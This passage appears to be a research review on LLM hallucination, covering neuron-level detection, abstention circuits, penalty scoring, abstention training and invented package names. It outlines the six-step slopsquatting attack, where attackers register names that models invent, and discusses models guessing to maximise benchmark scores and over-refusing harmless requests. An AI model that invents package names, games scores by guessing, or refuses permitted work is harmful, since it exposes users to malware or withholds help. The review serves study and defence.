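Gao and colleagues compared H-Neurons with random neurons for detecting hallucinations, but they describe no such comparison for when they scaled the neurons' activity. Tripling the activity of other neurons might also have weakened the models' resistance. None of the four tests counted errors on ordinary factual questions, so a link between H-Neurons and over-compliance does not show that silencing them makes answers more accurate.

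Gao and colleagues also do not establish whether silencing these neurons reduces the model's useful abilities. When choosing how many neurons to select, they favoured sets whose removal kept performance on TriviaQA high, but they report no test of general ability, such as mathematics or programming. They say that simple suppression is not enough and that preserving helpfulness remains a challenge.

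The misleading-context test gives a reason to expect some downside. Its compliance score is the share of questions that the model answers according to the supplied text. That text is false in this test, but a model also has to follow supplied text when it answers from a company manual or a search result. A lower score could mean that the model is better at judging when a document is false, or that it is less likely to use documents at all.

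### What other groups could reproduce

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search on Gemma 3 4B and its medical variant, MedGemma 4B. Their classifiers used two to nine neurons out of 348,160. They report AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer above a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Gemma's classifier reached 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on questions people had typed into a search engine. Detection worked in both models, though MedGemma's scores were slightly lower.

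The set of selected neurons was not stable. Of the 22 neurons that Cavus and colleagues selected in Gemma, 19 had activity closely correlated with that of neurons they had not selected. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty used in the selection tends to keep one and set the others' weights to zero, and a small change in the training data can change which one it keeps. Repeating the selection on resampled data produced sets that only partly overlapped. With a penalty that spreads weight across similar neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection still ranked near the top. The H-Neurons are therefore better understood as representatives of a larger group than as the place where hallucination happens.

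Silencing the H-Neurons lowered the share of correct answers from 49.6% to 47.2% on trivia in Gemma, and from 48.6% to 47.7% on biomedical questions in MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues take this as confirmation that the neurons as a group have a causal effect. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because silencing random neurons in the same layers of Gemma also lowered accuracy, to 48.2%, only one percentage point less than silencing the H-Neurons did. The significance test compared the silenced model with the original, not with the random control.

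Silencing "hallucination neurons" also produced fewer correct answers, which complicates the result. The model may have abstained more often, since the scoring counted an explicit "I don't know" as incorrect, or it may have lost some knowledge, and these figures can't separate the two. Cavus and colleagues did not test general ability, which they name as the most important follow-up.

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, found no causal effect. When they silenced H-Neurons in three models, the rate of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, well within chance variation. Tripling the neurons' activity changed the rate by a similarly small amount.

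Vaddi and Vaddi also trained classifiers in six subject areas, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.78 when training and test questions came from the same area, but only 0.56 when they came from different areas. The researchers conclude that hallucination has no universal signature in the neurons.

The tests don't fully support that conclusion, because they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. In the financial test, the model judges whether a news sentence is positive or negative, and in the programming test, it judges whether a piece of code has a security flaw. A model that gets these wrong has misjudged something without inventing anything. In the replication by Cavus and colleagues, where all the questions were factual, a classifier trained on trivia reached 0.87 on biomedical questions. There may be a fairly general signal for wrong facts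 that doesn't extend to every kind of mistake.

### An early push to answer and a late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, examined the choice between answering and abstaining, just before the model writes its first token. Abstentions tend to open in a limited number of ways, such as "Don't know" or "Insufficient evidence". Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin such replies and treated every other token as the start of an answer. They then defined a margin for each prompt *x*:

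$$\Delta(x) = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

The margin Δ(*x*) is the highest score of any answer-opening token minus the highest score of any abstention-opening token. If it is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. For example, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25 on one unanswerable question. At temperature 1, this makes the most likely answer-opening token about 26 times as probable as the most likely abstention-opening token.

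The researchers tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three benchmarks. The first contains questions that nobody can answer definitively, the second pairs questions with a passage that may lack the answer, and the third contains questions that require several documents, one of which is sometimes withheld. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the model then did.

Answerable questions usually had a higher margin than unanswerable ones, with a mean AUROC of 0.811. The models therefore contained information about which questions they could answer. Even so, 27% of the unanswerable questions had a margin of zero or more. This share ranged from 11% in Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

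Because each layer adds to the residual stream, the margin is approximately a sum of contributions from all the attention heads and MLPs. To find which of these components matter, Nguyen and colleagues gave each one a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that scales its output. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. Then they added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. They used the name Commit-Abstain Circuit for the components whose gates stayed closed in the first run or open in the second. This circuit contained a median of 5.2% of the components.

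Nguyen and colleagues also followed the margin through the layers on unanswerable questions. In the first 80% of the layers, the margin rose towards answering, whether or not the model eventually abstained. It then fell sharply when the model abstained. When the model answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through, then fell too little to change the outcome. The researchers describe this as a late correction that often fails to overturn an early push towards answering.

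Results from amplifying the components support part of this account. The table shows the averages for amplification factors up to 3 and for a policy that Nguyen and colleagues trained to make the decision instead.

| | Answerable questions declined | Unanswerable questions answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original models | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Answer-promoting components amplified | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Abstention-promoting components amplified | 41.5% | 19.7% |
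| Trained policy | 12.7% | about 24.5% |

Amplification reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and its effects are uneven at extreme settings. Amplifying the answer-promoting components tenfold nearly eliminated wrongful abstention, but amplifying the abstention-promoting ones a thousandfold still left many unanswerable questions answered.

The names of the two groups can be misleading. The gate training labels a component answer-promoting if it pushes towards answering more strongly on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such components help the models tell the two kinds of question apart, so removing them made the models worse at this. Removing them also turned many abstentions into answers, so developers could not simply delete them to make a model answer less.

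### A policy that mostly recovers answers

The trained policy is a small neural network that takes as input the contributions of 16 to 64 circuit components and estimates whether the question is answerable. It raised the share of correct decisions from 69.2% to 81.4% and cut refusals of answerable questions by a factor of 2.5. A policy that used the same number of components from outside the circuit reached only 69.4%. On two datasets not used in training, the gain averaged 6.9 percentage points.

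The 24.5% in the table can be calculated from the other figures if answerable and unanswerable questions were equally common, as the original models' results imply. Most of the improvement therefore comes from answering questions that the models had wrongly declined. The models would still answer about a quarter of the unanswerable questions, so the policy helps ordinary users much more than it protects against someone trying to get the models to invent answers.

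Nguyen and colleagues also did not check whether the recovered answers were right. They scored only the decision to answer, and their account excludes wrong answers to answerable questions. Kalai's birthday is one of the excluded cases, because the question has an answer but the model doesn't know it.

### A drive to comply or a failure of control

Gao and colleagues attribute made-up answers to a general tendency to comply, which also makes models give in to pushback and harmful requests. Nguyen and colleagues attribute them to a failure of control, in which the model has signs that it should abstain but answers anyway.

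Part of the first explanation is well supported, because helpful answers and inventions share a mechanism in a limited sense. The amplification results show that pushing a model towards answering produces more wanted and more unwanted answers. Ferrando and colleagues likewise found that a signal that promotes abstention also interferes with recall.

The trained policy reduced both wrongful abstention and invention, though, so a single drive can't explain everything. If one drive controlled all answering, any change that reduced wrongful abstention would increase invention. The policy could reduce both because the models contain information about answerability that they don't use when deciding whether to answer. This information isn't confined to the circuit. HaMI, an earlier detector that reads the models' full internal activity, made correct decisions 79.2% of the time on the same benchmarks,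 close to the policy's 81.4%.

The wider claim, that the same neurons also drive sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, rests mainly on the scaling experiment by Gao and colleagues. That experiment had no random control, and effects on factual accuracy elsewhere were tiny or absent, so the claim is only a plausible hypothesis. The evidence for a control failure is better, at least for questions that cannot be answered from the material given. This evidence suggests that developers can recover some of the lost answers without causing more inventions.

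### From quiz questions to package names

Most of this evidence comes from small open models. Ferrando and colleagues studied models of up to 9 billion parameters. Nguyen and colleagues did their main analysis on models of up to 14 billion and checked the policy at 27 and 35 billion. Gao and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the H-Neurons detected errors well. The only commercial model is Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is old by 2026 standards. Many newer systems reason in writing or search before they answer, which gives them more chances to change course after the first token. Nguyen and colleagues say they have only partly described what happens during generation.

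None of these experiments asked a model to name a software package, a decision that comes later in a response than the decision to answer a quiz question. The request for a program that reads Quibbex logs is reasonable and a model can mostly fulfil it, so the model is right to begin answering, and a margin measured at the first token would not reveal a problem. The model invents the name after writing `getpkg install`, where almost any likely continuation is a name and "I don't know" hardly fits.

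The familiarity signal might still help at that point. "Quibbex" is an unfamiliar word, like "Michael Joordan", and the "unknown" direction may activate on it. But Ferrando and colleagues measured that direction on names in the user's question, not on names the model was writing. `quibbex+parser` also ends in a word that appears in many real package names, which could make the whole name look familiar.

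## What models lose when they decline to answer

When a model says "I don't know", it avoids an error if its answer would have been wrong, but withholds a useful answer if it would have been right. How much is lost depends on how well the model can distinguish these cases. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and most tests of language models score the two the same.

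### Why guessing wins on most tests

A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model that guesses an unknown birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of a point, while one that abstains has none. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice on any question graded this way, because whatever a model believes about the possible answers, at least one of them has some chance of being right.

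If two models have the same knowledge, but one indicates uncertainty and the other always guesses, the one that guesses gets the higher score. A developer who chooses between them by score will therefore pick the one that guesses.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know". One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and each repair passes or fails a set of tests. On the tenth, WildBench, another language model rates each reply from 1 to 10. Its instructions may lead it to rate "I don't know" below a fair reply that contains invented facts.

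This is an argument about incentives, and Kalai and colleagues did not train a model to test it. *KARL* (2026) provides more direct evidence from reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that makes a model more likely to give the kinds of answers that earned high rewards. When the reward counted only right answers, accuracy improved, but the model stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated at a high rate.

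### Charging for wrong answers

Some exams, such as India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, deduct points for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose the same for language models. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that the instructions state. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score for answering is:

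$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} \;=\; \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75, and 9 at *t* = 0.9. The paper gives 2 for *t* = 0.75, which does not match its formula. Setting *t* to 0 gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

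Suppose a model is asked 100 questions. Its best answer has a 0.95 chance of being right on 40 of them, a 0.6 chance on 30 and a 0.2 chance on the other 30, and its confidence in each answer matches these probabilities. The table shows the expected results of four policies and their scores under three penalties.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, *t* = 0 | Score, *t* = 0.5 | Score, *t* = 0.9 |
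|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 62 | 38 | 0 | **62** | 24 | −280 |
| Answer above 0.5 | 56 | 14 | 30 | 56 | **42** | −70 |
| Answer above 0.9 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 38 | 36 | **20** |
| Never answer | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first, abstention prevents many more wrong answers than it loses right ones. By declining the 30 hardest questions, the model avoids 24 wrong answers and gives up 6 right ones. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 avoids only 12 more wrong answers and loses 18 more right ones.

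Whether the second step is worth taking depends on what the answers are for. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty would reflect the likely harm of a mistake, but they consider this impractical for a general test because the harm varies widely between users and applications. They prefer to state a threshold openly, even if it is somewhat arbitrary, so that one model can adapt to different thresholds. If the threshold is hidden, a model that often declines does well under some penalties and one that usually answers does well under others, so only a model that is always right can be best overall.

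"Why Language Models Hallucinate" calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it chooses correctly between answering and declining at every confidence threshold *t*. An auditor can check this by asking the same questions with different values of *t* and comparing the numbers of right and wrong answers. The paper also recommends adding penalties for wrong answers to established tests such as SWE-bench, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when hundreds of others reward guessing.

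### When the confidence is wrong

The policies in the table work only because the model's probabilities are accurate. If the model instead reports 0.95 confidence on the 30 questions it gets right only 20% of the time, then at a threshold of *t* = 0.9 it answers 70 questions and gets 44 right and 26 wrong, for a score of −190. An underconfident model that reports 0.85 for its 40 best questions answers nothing at the same threshold, and gives up 38 right answers to avoid 2 errors.

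Developers can fix the second model by recalibrating it. They give it questions with known answers, find that it is right 95% of the time when it reports 0.85, and raise that score to 0.95. Recalibration helps the overconfident model much less, because that model gives the same score to questions it can answer and questions it can't. Its score for all 70 drops to about 0.63, so a threshold of 0.9 rejects them all.

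So recalibration helps a model choose a sensible point on the trade-off between right and wrong answers, but improving the trade-off requires more information, some of which can be about the model's own reliability. Suppose the model learns to divide its 30 middling questions into 15 that it certainly knows and 15 on which it has a 0.2 chance of being right. It would still get 62 right if it answered everything, but with a threshold of 0.9 it would get 53 right instead of 38, with the same 2 errors. Learning more facts also improves the trade-off. If the model's chance of being right on all 30 middling questions rose to 0.95, it would get about 66 right and 4 wrong at the same threshold.

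Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, measured both effects in Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The model answered 2,000 questions from TriviaQA, and a scoring step estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The system showed an answer only if the estimate exceeded a threshold. These are the averages for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85:

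| Source of the estimate | Questions answered | Wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, uncorrected | 71.0% | 35.7% |
| Original model, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Learned selector, recalibrated | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Recalibration made the system much more cautious. The researchers trained the learned selector, a version of the model, on 8,000 of the model's own answers, each labeled right or wrong. The selector let the system answer more questions while making fewer errors per answer. When the researchers used the same labels only to adjust the original score, they got no improvement.

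The selector did less well on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. It answered 9.5% of them and got 43.0% of those wrong, which scored worse under the penalties than never answering. It still ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original model did, but its probabilities had been calibrated on TriviaQA and were less reliable on NQ-Open. Part of the measured error comes from strict grading, which counts an answer as wrong if it doesn't match a listed wording. In a review of 150 responses, Terven and colleagues found 40 correct answers that the software had marked wrong. Correcting these did not change the conclusion about either dataset.

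### How much current models decline

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, almost never abstained, whereas gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions. o4-mini would rank slightly higher on accuracy, with 24% right against 22%, but it gave almost three times as many wrong answers.

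Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is a more recent test of factual recall in fields including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which corresponds to *t* = 0.5. Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not right, including partial answers and abstentions. A model that answers most questions correctly can have a high hallucination rate while making few errors overall.

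These published figures are enough to estimate how often several models were right and wrong. The table includes two models from the April 2026 version of the benchmark, and their hallucination rates come from Money.it's *Il modello più costoso del mondo è anche il più allucinato*. Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
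| SimpleQA, 2025 | o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| SimpleQA, 2025 | gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |
| AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| AA-Omniscience, April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 35% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1, October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% |

The October pair shows how much the ranking depends on the penalty. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the benchmark, but Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54 against 46. Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions and about 17 fewer wrong ones. It is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about half the benefit of a right one. At *t* = 0.9, Carbon would score about 18, while Fable 5.1 would score −130, worse than a model that never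 answers. However, the benchmark's instructions do not tell models to follow that threshold, and Fable 5.1 might decline more questions if they did.

These models differ in knowledge as well as caution, so the gaps between them don't come from abstention alone. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate in October, 4%, but its net score isn't among the top three. Together, these figures imply that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

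A model can also get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly everything. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, which has only about a billion parameters. The rate can also rise while a model improves overall. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 answers more often than Opus 4.8 when it is unsure, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, but its net score still rose by 7 points.

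On the original version of the benchmark, the best net score rose from 33 in April to 43 in August and 44 in September, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the lead. The highest accuracy rose from 57% to 67% over the same period. The October scores cannot be compared with these because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy.

### Questions that have no answer

Every SimpleQA question has an answer, so a model that declines one either loses a correct answer or avoids an error. Users also ask questions that have no answer or leave out necessary information. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of such questions, including ones with false premises, unknown answers and outdated information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and additional training in reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average, even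 in mathematics and science.

Reasoning had looked more promising in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, where the early reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview left more questions unanswered than the corresponding models without reasoning training. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models could use the extra thinking to recognise gaps in their knowledge. The difference between the tests may explain the conflicting results. Reasoning training relies heavily on problems that have a solution, so it may teach a model to keep looking for one even when the question has none.

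*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models contain internal information about whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain when it is not. Nguyen and colleagues described a similar failure of control in smaller models.

The request for a package that reads Quibbex logs belongs to this group. No such package exists, so a model loses no correct answers by declining to name one. But it does lose them when the same caution makes it withhold the name of an obscure package that exists.

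Hintsanen (2026) measured this loss on a very small scale in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut GPT-4o-mini's hallucination rate from 38% to zero on 50 questions, but the model also declined one of the ten it should have answered. Accuracy rose to 98% because the model should have declined the other 40 questions. A program that declined everything would have scored 80%. If most of the questions had been answerable, declining one in ten of those would have lowered accuracy much more.

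### Rewarding "I don't know" during training

Developers can put the penalty into training as well as into tests. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams, with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1. They varied the reward for abstaining, *r*, which changes the confidence at which answering pays:

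$$p - (1-p) > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{1+r}{2}$$

The table gives this threshold and the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions after training.

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite 2B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen 4B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 49 / 51 / 0 | 61 / 39 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46 / 46 / 7 | 60 / 33 / 7 |
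| 0 | 0.5 | 15 / 6 / 78 | 56 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10 / 41 |

When the reward for abstaining is −0.5, neither model abstains, as the formula predicts. A random guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so guessing never scores lower on average than abstaining. As the reward rises, Qwen loses about 13 right answers per 100 questions and avoids 29 wrong ones, while Granite stops answering completely. With only about 100 test questions, differences of a few points could be chance, but Granite's change is too large for that.

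Granite could also have scored slightly higher with a different policy. With *r* = 0, it answered about 21 questions in 100 and got 15 right. If it had kept doing so when *r* was 0.3, it would have scored about 32 points per 100 questions, compared with 30 for abstaining on all of them. The collapse therefore isn't just a sensible response to a generous reward.

The training method helps explain the collapse. Jha and colleagues used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of replies to each question, then makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. *KARL* traces the collapse to groups that contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In such a group, abstaining always earns an above-average reward, so the model learns to abstain more. Once it abstains in every sample, all the rewards are equal and learning stops.

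Training that rewards abstention can also produce a model that never abstains. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite said "I don't know" in only 0.03% of cases before training. The algorithm had almost no abstentions to reward, and after training Granite never abstained. Terven and colleagues also point out that if every sampled reply is an answer, raising the confidence threshold lowers all the rewards by the same amount, so the differences between them stay the same.

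To teach Granite to abstain, Jha and colleagues first trained it on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning, it got 35% of the mathematics problems right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 39%. They present this as halving the errors of the original model, which got 46% right and 54% wrong. With reinforcement learning alone, however, Granite got 66% right and 34% wrong, so teaching it to abstain led to 31 fewer right answers per 100 problems and only 8 fewer errors.

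Several groups have changed the reward to prevent collapse. *TIAR* (2026) notes that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile once the probability of being correct exceeds 0.5. It replaces the zero with a reward that falls from 1 if every attempt at the question fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. This gives the model a stronger incentive to abstain when it usually fails and to answer when it usually succeeds, but the threshold remains 0.5, so the scheme does not suit uses where errors do much more harm than abstaining.

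*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a similar reward for agents that search for information. It treats very hard questions as if they had a minimum chance of success, so the agent doesn't give up on them too early. It also subtracts a penalty that changes during training to discourage collapse.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) argues that the problem lies in treating "I don't know" as one more reply the model can choose. Its theory, offered as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and colleagues, is that a scoring rule may make selective abstention the best policy without giving the training algorithm a way to reach it. The paper instead favours rewarding the model for correct answers and for accurately stating its confidence, and leaving the decision to abstain for later.

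The results from Terven and colleagues agree with this. They trained Qwen3-14B in twelve reinforcement-learning runs, varying how many replies the algorithm compared, which thresholds the model saw and whether the penalty matched the threshold. None of these changes helped consistently. The runs took almost 24 hours in total, while training the three versions of the selector took less than two. Checking answers after the model had written them gave the clearer gain, although the comparison wasn't controlled because the two methods used different data and amounts of training.

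### Declining because a request looks harmful

Abstention is meant for questions a model is unsure about, but a safety refusal can matter more when the model is confident. If someone asks how to make a poison, accurate instructions are more dangerous than wrong ones.

Researchers measure over-refusal by giving a model harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a frozen process, and counting how many it declines. They also need harmful requests, because a model that agrees to everything will never over-refuse.

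Over-refusal loses many right answers for each error it avoids. Suppose the model in the 100-question example declines 10 of the 40 questions it is best at because they contain alarming words. On average, it loses 9.5 right answers and avoids half an error, which is 19 right answers lost per error avoided. Raising the confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lost only 1.5 right answers per error avoided.

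A test of factual accuracy can hide this loss. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not get right. A model that gets 60 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 therefore has a rate of 50%. If further safety training makes it decline 20 of the questions it used to get right, the rate falls to 33% (20 of 60). The model looks more reliable, but it makes as many errors as before and gives a third fewer right answers.

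A model can be too cautious about harm and still too bold about facts, because developers train these behaviours with different examples and rewards. A grader for harmful content rewards a refusal to write a password stealer, but it doesn't check whether the packages in an ordinary program exist. A grader that checks only for right answers gives no credit for "I don't know". A model trained with both might refuse to explain how to end a computer process, then confidently recommend `quibbex+parser`, a package that doesn't exist. There is only weak evidence for Gao and colleagues' idea of a single drive to comply, which would suggest that both kinds of caution rise and fall together.

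### Answers between certainty and silence

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. As Kalai and colleagues summarise it, a model should preferably express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than confidently give information that may be wrong. This guidance does not specify how confident a model must be to answer, so a model that declines whenever its confidence is below 0.95 and one that declines only below 0.3 could arguably both follow it.

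The guidance also allows for options besides answering and declining. Kalai and colleagues mention that a model can also show uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking questions. They note that stating exact probabilities can sound absurd, as in "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th."

Leaving out a doubtful claim is especially useful in long answers, because it can remove an error while keeping the rest of the answer. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a test with 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Models that did more reasoning wrote longer answers with more claims, which gave them more opportunities for error.

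For the Quibbex user, the model could write a program that reads the log files with the programming language's built-in tools, and add that it knows of no package that does this. The user would get working code and lose only the name of a package that doesn't exist.

Deciding when the model should mention an obscure package that probably exists is harder. If installing a malicious package does 99 times as much harm as a correct name does good, the penalty for an error is 99 points and *t* is 0.99. The model's confidence estimates must then be accurate at that level for packages it rarely saw in training. In the NQ-Open test by Terven and colleagues, about a third of the answers that passed a threshold of only 0.85 were marked wrong.

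## Invented package names from 2024 to 2026

An invented package name usually wastes only a few minutes of a programmer's time, unless an attacker has already registered it.

### How slopsquatting works

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, breaks the attack into six steps, which in general terms are these:

1. The attacker asks one or more models for code and checks which of the packages they name are missing from the registry.
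2. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A programmer later asks the same model, or a related one, for similar code.
4. The model writes code that uses the invented name.
5. The programmer installs the package, and the installer fetches the attacker's version.
6. The attacker's code runs on the programmer's computer.

Publishing a package on PyPI or npm is free, and neither reviews a first upload. The main cost is paying for the models' answers. Churilov estimates this at about $1,160 for a search as large as his own, or about 50 cents for each of the 2,282 invented names he found.

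The attack fails if the model doesn't repeat the name, if the programmer notices something odd, or if the registry removes the package in time.

Nesbitt, who writes about package registries, traces the word "slopsquatting" to an April 2025 conversation with Seth Larson, a security developer at the Python Software Foundation, about the logs that registries keep of requests for missing packages. These logs show which nonexistent names people and programs are already trying to install, so an attacker who obtained one could skip the work of finding names to register.

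### The 2024 baseline

The first large measurement came from Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. They tested 16 models in Python and 14 of those in JavaScript, using about 19,200 prompts per language, and collected 576,000 code samples. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming Q&A site Stack Overflow. A language model wrote the other half from the descriptions of popular packages.

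The researchers collected the install commands in each answer. They also asked the model which packages its code needed, and which packages would help with the original task. They counted a name as hallucinated if it was missing from the registry's package list on 10 January 2024. An invented name that someone had already registered counted as real, so the true rates may be higher.

The models named 2.23 million packages, of which 19.7% did not exist. The rate of invented packages averaged 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59% in Python, and CodeLlama 7B the highest, 35.71% in JavaScript. The models invented 205,474 different names.

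Spracklen and colleagues tested whether invented names recur by taking 500 prompts that had produced one and running each ten more times. The same name appeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases and in none of them in 39%. An attacker can run the same test and register only the names that recur.

A low temperature setting may have inflated the 43%. In their main experiment, the researchers asked for lists of packages at a temperature of 0.01, at which a model gives nearly the same list every time. If they also used this temperature for the repetition test, the names would recur more often than in a chat product, which samples at a higher temperature.

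Excluding unlikely tokens during sampling slightly raised the rate of invented package names. In the OpenAI models, the rate rose only a little as the temperature increased from 0 to 1, but climbed steeply above 1. These results fit the Quibbex example, in which the invented name was the most likely one.

Most of the invented names were not misspellings. In Python, 13.4% were within two edits of a real package name, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one character. Another 37.9% were three to five edits away, and the rest were six or more edits away. The study measured only the number of edits, although Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?* describes 38% of the names as blends of two real ones. Just 0.17% of the Python names belonged to deleted packages, while 8.7% belonged to real JavaScript packages.

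Spracklen and colleagues also showed four models real and invented names and asked whether each was a valid Python package. Three of the models were right more than 75% of the time, even about names they had invented themselves. CodeLlama tended to call every name valid. So some models have information about which names are real that they don't use when writing code. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar pattern with unanswerable questions.

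Models that named a wider variety of packages also invented more packages, as expected from the conflict between breadth and validity. The models with the lowest rates of invented packages kept to well-known ones and still scored best on a standard programming test. But that test consists of short, self-contained functions, so it is weak evidence of how these models would do on a task that needs an obscure package.

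### Five newer models on the same prompts

In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models and collected one answer per prompt, 199,840 in all. He extracted the package names from install commands and from import statements, the lines that load a package into a program. In November he looked up the names in the live registries. He counted a name as missing only if two separate lookups failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart.

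He also compared each package's creation date with the time of the model's answer to distinguish packages that already existed from names the model had invented and someone had registered afterwards.

The table shows the percentage of named packages that did not exist, with the OpenAI models from 2024 for comparison. The combined 2024 figures are calculated from the counts that Spracklen and colleagues published. Churilov's figures are from the fourth version of his paper and replace the widely quoted range of 4.62–6.10% from earlier versions.

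| Model | Python | JavaScript | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024 study) | 3.59 | 4.00 | 3.76 |
| GPT-4 (2024 study) | 4.05 | 5.29 | 4.58 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024 study) | 5.76 | 8.65 | 6.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 3.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 4.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64 | 2.74 | 4.77 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 4.80 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95 | 2.67 | 5.02 |

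Churilov concludes that the newer models perform as well as the best commercial models of 2024. However, the results differ by language. All five newer models invent package names less often in JavaScript than any of the older ones, but none of them beats GPT-4 Turbo or GPT-4 in Python. The comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues got most of their names by asking the models for lists, while Churilov took his from the models' code.

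The prompts had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have seen them in training, which would make their rates look better than they are. DeepSeek's service may have switched to a different model during or shortly after the test.

Churilov writes that the gap between open and commercial models has closed at the frontier, but the only open model he tested, DeepSeek V3.2, is a large one. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average hallucination rate of 24.7% in Python for eight models, some with fewer than 2 billion parameters. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters invented almost half of the package names it gave. People who run a small model on their own computer may therefore still face rates like those of 2024.

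The rate also depends on the prompts. Across the five models in Churilov's study, it was 2.3–3.1% for questions from Stack Overflow and 4.8–5.4% for model-written prompts. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested locally run models and found rates of up to 10% on routine programming tasks, but 40–73% on prompts they designed to draw out invented names.

### Correct code that counted as an invention

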